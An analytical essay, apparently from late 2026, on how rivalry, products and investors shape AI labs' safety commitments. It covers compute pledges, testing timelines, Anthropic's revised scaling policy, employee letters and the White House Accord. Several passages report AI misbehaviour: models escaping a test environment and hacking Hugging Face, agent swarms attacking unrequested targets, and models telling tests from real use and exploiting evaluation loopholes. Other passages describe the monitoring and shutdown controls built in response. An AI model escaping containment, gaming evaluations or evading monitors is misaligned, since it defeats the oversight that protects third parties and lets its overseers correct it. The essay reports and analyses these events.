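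Most of the unflattering cases in the record concern OpenAI, and many come from people who had left or who spoke anonymously. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said it had never taken back anyone's shares, but some decisions presumably went unreported because of the agreements. Google, Meta and xAI come up much less often, which isn't evidence that they are more careful. Labs have an obvious reason to keep quiet about skipping a test, and they may also keep quiet about abandoning a risky project. Safe Superintelligence would be the natural comparison, since it has no customers, but it hasn't released a model whose testing anyone could examine.

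### What became of the 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find out how to control an AI far more intelligent than people. It pledged 20 percent of "the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over the next four years.

The words "to date" fixed the amount of compute promised while OpenAI's total kept growing, so the promise was smaller than it sounds. If the total doubled every year, 20 percent of the July 2023 stock would be only 1.25 percent of OpenAI's total by July 2027. The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

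About six people who knew the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power, however the figure was interpreted. OpenAI reviewed each team's allocation every quarter, and researchers could request more chips in between, but its leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a lack of chips held up its more ambitious ideas. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, within days of the departures of the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

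OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach with more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. That July, the company told five US senators that it would still devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). This version of the pledge is much easier to keep, since testing a product before its release is arguably safety-related research. The original pledge's four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still say it has time to meet it.

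Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which also use chips. But nobody has linked a refused request for chips to a competitor's launch. Office politics may also have mattered. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its chips. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after that. Another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning, and if so, politics can't fully explain the shortage.

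A shortage of chips seems to me the most likely main cause, and it can happen without a rival. ChatGPT would have created enormous demand for OpenAI's chips even if no other company had offered a chatbot.

### Six percent, for one week

In the one week that Anthropic measured in 2026, safety used about 6 percent of research compute. Based on the company's accounts, research and model development probably used between $5 billion and $6.5 billion of compute in the first half of that year. If the measured week was typical, safety used roughly $300 million to $390 million, or around 4 percent of all the company's compute.

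The estimate depends on best-effort labels, and small changes in the labels matter a lot when the figure is this low. If only 2 percent of the compute that Anthropic counted as capability research belonged under safety, the share would rise from 6 to about 8 percent. The share could also be too high, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is partly product development that customers would pay for anyway.

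Anthropic's 6 percent and OpenAI's 20 percent are not directly comparable. OpenAI pledged a share of a fixed stock of compute to a particular research problem, whereas Anthropic estimated the share of one week's research that went to safety more broadly. A single week also cannot show how competition affects safety work. That would require the same measurement every month, through a few launches by rivals, to see whether safety researchers lose chips when the company is in a hurry.

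### From six months to a few days

OpenAI allowed six months to test GPT-4, which it released in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. In the spring of 2024, it allowed about a week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. By April 2025, it was giving some testers only days.

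The immediate source of pressure on GPT-4o's safety testing was the May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had chosen. Three people told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry through a new testing protocol to meet it. The company sent invitations to the launch party before testing had begun. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, Windows Central reports.

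*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (April 2025) reports that eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had reduced the time and resources for testing and that the process had become less thorough. Some researchers said OpenAI no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons. One current tester called the approach "reckless" and said this was a time for more caution.

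The press accounts mention competition with Google, Meta and xAI, but mostly as background. None of them cites a memo or meeting showing that someone shortened a test because of a rival. Refusing to move a launch date does not by itself show competitive pressure, because a company with a monopoly can do the same.

Four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI gave a different explanation for shorter tests in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It wrote that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated evaluations to keep up. Experts would still examine some models in depth. This could explain much of the change. Twelve updates a year, each tested for two weeks, receive about as much testing in total as one new model tested for six months, and an update to a familiar model should need less testing than GPT-4 did.

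But automation doesn't explain why people inside the company thought the tests had become worse. Later the same month, OpenAI's automated tests missed the flattery in a GPT-4o update, although some expert testers had found the model slightly off. Testing has also become harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the International AI Safety Report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The same amount of testing may therefore give less assurance than it did two years ago.

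In October 2024 Anthropic also loosened one of its testing rules, raising the longest interval between comprehensive assessments from three months' worth of improvements to six. A longer interval can leave time for better tests, so this change alone is weak evidence of how much the company cared about safety.

### Rules that mention rivals

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to develop or release. A model with "High" capability in a field such as biology or cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

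In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause under which it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is direct evidence that OpenAI takes rivals into account, though it shows only what OpenAI might do. Fortune (2025) reports criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation.

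OpenAI attached four conditions to any such adjustment. It would first have to confirm that the risks in the world had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective (presumably than the rival's). The last condition prevents a simple downward spiral, because if two labs each had to stay more careful than the other, neither could justify falling to the other's level. But a third lab without such a rule could still lead both to weaken their safeguards, so the least careful frontier developer would determine the minimum for everyone.

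The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks. If a rival has already released a model that helps people build weapons, a second such model may add little to the danger. OpenAI could then relax its safeguards and truthfully say that it hadn't made things much worse.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have used the clause and may not keep it. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still applying the existing capability levels in September.

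### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched levels of safeguards to levels of capability. The original text, as quoted in PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place in time. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

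Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The last row of the table below is inferred from what the appendix leaves out.

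| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
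| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Several labs are close together, and at least one has weak or unproven safeguards | No commitment to delay |

That last situation looks a lot like 2026. Rivals have been only months behind Anthropic, and labs struggle to get strong evidence about each other's internal safeguards. So the promise to delay covers a comfortable lead and a well-behaved industry, but not a close race among labs that don't trust each other, which is the dangerous case in most of the formal models.

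The question may soon be practical. Anthropic defines a highly capable model, for now, as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. By the autumn, the company was warning investors that it might imminently have a model that meets what appears to be the same definition.

### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic gives competition as a reason. It calls the issue a collective action problem and argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quotes, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors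 were "blazing ahead".

This is the best evidence in the record that rivalry changed a safety commitment. But Anthropic changed the rule in anticipation that a careless rival might overtake it if it paused, a situation it says "has not yet arisen".

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gives reasons that are less about competitors. It had expected to know when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available by the time it ended. One company might also be unable to implement some of the safeguards for future models alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting a model against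 theft by the most capable states as "currently not possible".

A monopolist would have had these problems too, but it could have kept the promise by stopping and lost only money and time. Anthropic would also have lost its place at the frontier. Technical difficulty made a pause likely under the old policy, and competition made a pause more damaging to the company. I doubt that Anthropic would have rewritten the policy if only one of these had been true, though a company that wanted to keep growing might have done so anyway.

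The order of events supports this reading. Anthropic put its third level of safeguards in place in May 2025 and found that it could do so alone "at reasonable costs". It rewrote the policy before it reached the levels whose costs looked unreasonable. That is a discouraging precedent for voluntary commitments, which are meant to bind a company when they are hard to keep. However, Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it published the new text and its reasons on the day the change took effect instead of quietly breaking the rule.

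In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. He considers the Wall Street Journal's explanation, that Anthropic was responding to competitive pressure, oversimplified but not wrong.

The new policy is stricter about disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that other labs already impose, the report must compare Anthropic with those labs, and its board and independent trust must approve. Outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted a lot of it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the most significant update to the policy so far. Anthropic updated the policy's web page again on 26 May 2026, so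 the text now in force may differ from version 3.0.

### OpenAI slows down

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then slowed its own training, which much of the racing literature would not predict.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release for about two weeks. When it announced the pause on 18 August, it had resumed some of the work, but its largest planned run was still on hold while it studied smaller ones. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that it also moved resources towards safety. Meanwhile, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release, and had stopped internal work on the model that didn't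 meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first, in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable models, with the aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it.

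The Chinese business journalist 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that monitoring takes compute equal to about 20 percent of the inference that OpenAI monitors, with large differences between tasks. Constantin overstates this by describing it as a fifth of the machine. Still, a lab that monitored half of its compute at that rate would need extra chips equal to 10 percent of its total. Whether to count those chips as safety compute is another labelling problem, and the answer could matter more than any change in the amount of safety research.

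The pause is more impressive because of its timing. OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18 percent between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed that it was falling behind Anthropic. Stopping a training run under these conditions suggests that competition does not always override caution.

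Online commenters whom 刘 quotes gave less flattering explanations, suggesting that the pause was marketing or that "safety" might become a convenient excuse for a training run that had gone badly. People outside the company can't easily tell which explanation is right. A lab whose models have just broken into another company also has legal and reputational reasons to stop, regardless of its views on superintelligence. In the case of Astra, OpenAI was following a rule it had already published, which suggests that such rules can bind a lab at least for a while.

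The pause may also have done little to weaken OpenAI's competitive position. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, and that the pause would affect later ones. In Gan's model, a racing lab that arrives a month late loses about 2.75 percent of its expected payoff, so a two-week delay would reduce the payoff by less than 1.5 percent. A delay of a year would be a much harder test. By early December the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model.

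Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, disclosed breaches on 30 July and said that it had stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Stopping the tests removed one source of accidents but also a way of finding out what the models could do, so it is hard to tell whether the decision helped or harmed safety.

A second, longer halt may have begun at OpenAI on 20 September, after another model reached the internet from its test environment. The source for this, SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), is weak because it is a page of AI-written news summaries. In November, OpenAI published a list of safeguards that would address such an incident. It now trains its models without an internet connection, stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, and can halt a research model's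 output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Accounts differ on what happened to OpenAI's safety staff in the same period. The Financial Times reported that in July the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A reorganisation could fit both accounts, so the number of safety teams is a poor measure of how much priority a company gives to safety.

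### Did the labs copy each other upwards?

Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards, and it now counts that race among the policy's successes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and some companies have built filters against biological weapons that resemble Anthropic's. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025.

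In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach (2026) is sceptical. He points out that labs under the same regulatory pressure might have written similar policies without copying anyone, which makes the claim of a race to the top harder to refute than it looks.

OpenAI published its framework about three months after Anthropic's, well before the laws in California, New York and the European Union that now require large developers to publish such documents. Compliance with those laws therefore can't explain the first policies. Anticipation of regulation might, because governments held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, between the two publications. *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델* (2026) also provides some direct evidence of influence, reporting that OpenAI acknowledges its debt to other labs' policies in a footnote to its framework.

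Regulators better explain the more recent documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework whose stated purpose is to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The two explanations overlap. Anthropic says voluntary policies helped shape these laws, and if it is right, one lab's policy spread to a few others and governments then required it of the rest. That would be a success for Anthropic's strategy, though one that depended on governments.

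Written safety frameworks spread most easily between labs. A framework takes a few people's time, while a pause means losing revenue and market position. If labs were racing to the top, they would probably copy expensive decisions too, but there is much less sign of that. Anthropic chose to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two months later because the government asked it to. OpenAI's slower work on Astra followed its own rules and an accident it had had.

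Weaker safety terms can also spread. OpenAI made its safeguards partly dependent on its rivals' behaviour in April 2025, and Anthropic did something similar ten months later. I know of no evidence that Anthropic took the idea from OpenAI, and both may have noticed the same problem independently. But when policies are getting stronger, people cite this kind of resemblance as proof of a race to the top.

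Dubach suggests comparing how fast capabilities and safety practices spread between labs. Based on the evidence up to May 2026, he thinks capabilities spread faster. I think that is probably right for costly safety practices. Competitors have matched each other's models within months, while the security levels Anthropic once planned to require of itself are still recommendations.

### What customers ask for

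Competition could also help safety if customers chose the more careful lab. Anthropic sells to companies such as Pfizer, United Airlines and Novo Nordisk, which could lose a lot if a model produces a made-up figure or fails to follow an instruction. In Tsoy's model of travel agencies and their chatbots, a business likewise pays for safety because it bears the cost of visible failures.

It is hard to find a contract that Anthropic won for this reason. Dubach attributes these deals to ordinary procurement contests. The insurer AIG reports that underwriting became eight to ten times faster in a pilot, which is a benefit of capability. Anthropic's customers probably value reliability, but there is no public figure for how much extra they pay for it.

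Reliability also covers only part of what safety researchers worry about. An agent that stays within its permissions is useful to a customer such as an insurer and reassuring to everyone else. But the insurer has no reason to ask how a lab guards its most capable internal model, and gains nothing if the lab spends six months checking that model before using it for research. A model can also act unsafely before any customer buys it, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

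Some customers want fewer restrictions. Anthropic's terms banned the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the US Department of Defense tried to renegotiate them. When Anthropic refused, the department designated it a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic sued, and on 26 March 2026 a federal judge granted it a preliminary injunction, finding that the government had retaliated against it for drawing public attention to the dispute. Anthropic kept its restrictions at the risk of losing a very large customer to rivals that were ready to take the work. It may have done so on principle, or because giving in would have driven away staff and other customers. It could afford to refuse partly because thousands of other companies were paying it. A lab that depended on one government for its chips would have found refusing much harder.

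## What researchers, lab staff and executives say

A lab's conduct rarely shows why it acted. Since the summer of 2026, many people inside the labs have said publicly what they think determines the pace of AI development, and they often cite competition. AI researchers in general have instead answered surveys about whether and when today's methods can produce general intelligence.

### Two surveys

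In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large society of AI researchers, published a survey for its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research. One question was how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76 percent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". If they were right, the labs are spending their revenue on scaling up an approach that will probably not lead to superintelligence.

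That answer looks less plausible now, though it is hard to say how much less. Successors to the models of early 2025 have settled famous mathematical problems and now do much of the labs' research. But the respondents have the same defence as LeCun, which is that the labs have done more than scale up.

About 82 percent of the same researchers thought that general AI should be publicly owned if private companies developed it, but 70 percent opposed halting the research until someone could guarantee its safety. They seem to have worried more about who would own general AI than about the research continuing.

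The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, published newer forecasts in June 2026. It had asked experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

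The word "every" makes this a demanding milestone, because AI falling short in just one profession would delay it. The autumn's proofs therefore don't refute the forecasts. But the respondents answered in April and May, before several labs reported that summer that AI was speeding up their research, and many would probably give earlier dates now.

The date also affects how much products matter. Investors might support a lab without customers for three or four years, but probably not for 24. If the forecasters are right, somebody has to pay for chips until the middle of the century, and selling AI services is the most obvious way to raise the money.

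Neither question was about rivals, customers or investors, and nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of lab staff about them. The closest substitute is a letter that more than a thousand lab staff signed.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The letter appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Mowshowitz reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say society may therefore need the option of gaining more time, but each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". So they ask the US government to support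 an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The AI workers are not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said they don't want a pause, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

The request had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and the programmer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324. Many signatories were very senior, including Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI over its safety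 priorities, signed as an Anthropic employee. Mowshowitz found that xAI was the only company conspicuously missing.

Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, counted the signatures on the first evening and compared them with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Staff | Signatories | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
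| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, and five times as likely as Google DeepMind's. People who worry about AI may choose to work at Anthropic, and signing is easier when the chief executive has signed. The staff figures presumably include salespeople and lawyers, and Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, so the low percentages don't mean that most researchers disagreed.

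A signature is also weak evidence of how worried the signer is. Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter "softpedaling". He objected in particular to its opening claim that a better future is possible but "not guaranteed", because he says the experts are arguing over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or more than 90 percent. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is vague in places but thinks the organisers were right to keep it vague, because people with very different fears could then sign the same text.

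The letter supports the claim about rivalry much better than the claim about products. It contains nothing about customers, sales or investors, and it describes countries as under the same pressure as companies. The signatories Mowshowitz quotes give similar reasons. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI writes that competition favours those "willing to move fastest and accept the most risk", whether companies or countries. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, who helped train a model on simulated users' ratings, fears an international race to the bottom. The claim that the pressure makes companies "put out products faster than they know how to control" may well be true, but it comes from Wildeford, an outsider, and not from the insiders quoted beside him.

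### From an optional pause to a speed limit

On 4 June, before the letter, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It said the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", but it did not pause its own development.

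Buntz noted that Anthropic had just raised $65 billion and confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for its share offering. Its president, Daniela Amodei, had told Bloomberg that the companies at the frontier "are just going to need access to capital". A company can consistently want the option to pause while raising money to grow, but one about to sell shares on the strength of its growth has good reason to prefer having that option to using it.

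In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei wanted AI rules modelled on those for aircraft, with compulsory testing before release. He thought AI might one day need to be treated more like nuclear material, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

By September, Amodei had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that labs must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

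Neither reason is commercial. But Amodei also wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the risks worse, an unusually plain statement from the head of a company preparing to list its shares. He had made a similar point in a January essay, which Quartz reports called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap".

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and that step need not slow it down. The slowdown would come in the other two steps, when rivals would slow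 down too, and Amodei says labs could then do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The labs in Gan's model would make the same choice. But nobody has seen whether Anthropic would accept a slowdown if it meant losing its advantage.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements. Labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The fourth element, speed limits, would keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the fifth would pace the frontier in general. Amodei suggested that a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a lab made such a model every six months and got no use from it while waiting, the rule would lengthen each cycle by a third to a half. The real delay would be shorter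 because people and older models could keep working.

The November plan therefore covers a lab's own use of its models, which the June plan did not. Amodei still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

He also concedes part of an old criticism of Anthropic, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes the company makes up for this by pulling others towards better practices. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is the recruiter's own account, but it is plausible because labs compete fiercely for researchers. This influence depends mostly on competition for staff, so a lab with no products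 could have it too.

### Statements that cost the speaker something

Lab staff see models that the public doesn't, and some of them know how their lab allocates chips and why it chose a launch date. Their statements are even stronger evidence when making them could hurt their employer. By that standard, the July letter is only moderately good evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Some September statements were riskier for the people who made them.

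On 6 September Pachocki published an essay, "An Alien Mind". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes. He didn't believe any lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. Two days later it announced its Navier–Stokes proof, which Axios says came from an unreleased model more powerful than Astra.

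Pachocki is one of the few people who could slow OpenAI down, and the company had paused some of its training in August. He still left room for continuing at full speed for a while, and he criticised all the labs together, which is easier than criticising only his own.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving and wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought both were racing straight to self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

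Coxon quit his job about ten weeks before Anthropic's record share offering. Hubinger kept his, but told prospective shareholders that the company had no solution to its most serious problem. Neither had an obvious selfish motive for speaking out. Their statements are good evidence that some well-placed people sincerely believe the labs are racing dangerously, but weaker evidence of how many believe it, because employees who are content with the pace have little reason to say so.

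Even Coxon's charge doesn't single out products as the cause. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for business customers and investors, and also to reach superintelligence first. An employee may feel the hurry every day without being able to tell which kind of competition causes it.

### Excuses and regulatory capture

People can be sincere about the danger and still hold a flattering view of what causes it. An executive who says "we would slow down if the others did" attributes the company's speed to its rivals, and the company doesn't have to do anything until a rival accepts the offer. Any lab can make that offer, including one that would find a new reason to hurry after a rival accepted.

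A lab that says it would rather not race could also be telling the truth, as the firms that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe would be. And if labs are in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of danger, where expectations decide the outcome, saying so publicly might do some good. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project became substantially more optimistic after the July letter.

A company's lobbying is better evidence of its intentions than its essays are. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accuses technology companies of having long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Anthropic has a better record, having supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. But disclosure is easy for a large lab, and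 none of these laws slowed Anthropic's model development.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the sharpest criticism of Amodei's November plan, calling it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The phrase means that companies have bent regulation to serve themselves, often by hindering smaller competitors. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

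Some people who want strict rules share this suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees "absolutely" with Amodei about commercial incentives, and blames the danger on companies racing for market share and investors' money. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning that race. When the September essay appeared, the company was preparing its share offering and boasting of a $30 trillion addressable market, roughly what it could earn if it won every possible customer. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all.

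Whether the charge is fair depends on the rule. Compulsory audits and embedded evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its budget, so they do protect the big labs to some extent. A rule that held every lab to the same rate of improvement would preserve their current order, which would suit Anthropic very well. But the 60-to-90-day wait would first constrain whichever lab had the strongest model, while its rivals caught up, so it would hurt Anthropic most if Anthropic is in front.

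Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. They are unlikely to have done so if they thought the plan served only Anthropic, though all three companies might gain from rules that kept newcomers out. A rule can be good even if the company that proposes it profits from it. Drug safety laws, for example, probably help large drug companies.

### The White House Accord

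The US government has so far preferred promises to rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". Commercial interests also make a pause harder for politicians to consider. Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is now tied to AI, so a slowdown would hurt voters' savings as well as the labs' sales.

On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Under its terms, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

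1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking into or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
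4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but the Accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

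The controls apply during training as well as after release, so they should cover models that the public never sees, which a rule about products would not. The ban on unintended hacking looks like a direct response to the summer's incidents, which three of the signatories' companies had disclosed.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models or how much compute it may use, and none requires a wait between models, so Gan doesn't expect the Accord to slow the labs. A company that took the duty to fix problems seriously might have to stop a training run, but it would decide that for itself. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also backed more data centres when he unveiled the Accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety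 pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Huang's company earns most of its money from data-centre chips, and he seems unlikely to sign a text that rationed them.

Amodei later wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. That overstates the similarity, because an auditor who assesses a company's controls doesn't necessarily have an employee's access to its models and training. Zuckerberg described the Accord more modestly as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). He also said that the companies wanted to give the American people "and our customers" confidence that the technology works as intended. So at least one signatory saw the kind of commercial use for safety that Tsoy's model predicts, in which buyers pay for products they can trust.

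The July letter had asked for an international effort, but the Accord covers six American companies. Three days after the signing, The Star reported that Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety despite Xi summit progress*, 2026). The White House had, however, just taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. Through a hotline, each government could learn that something had gone wrong in the other's labs, but neither could check how fast the other's labs are progressing.
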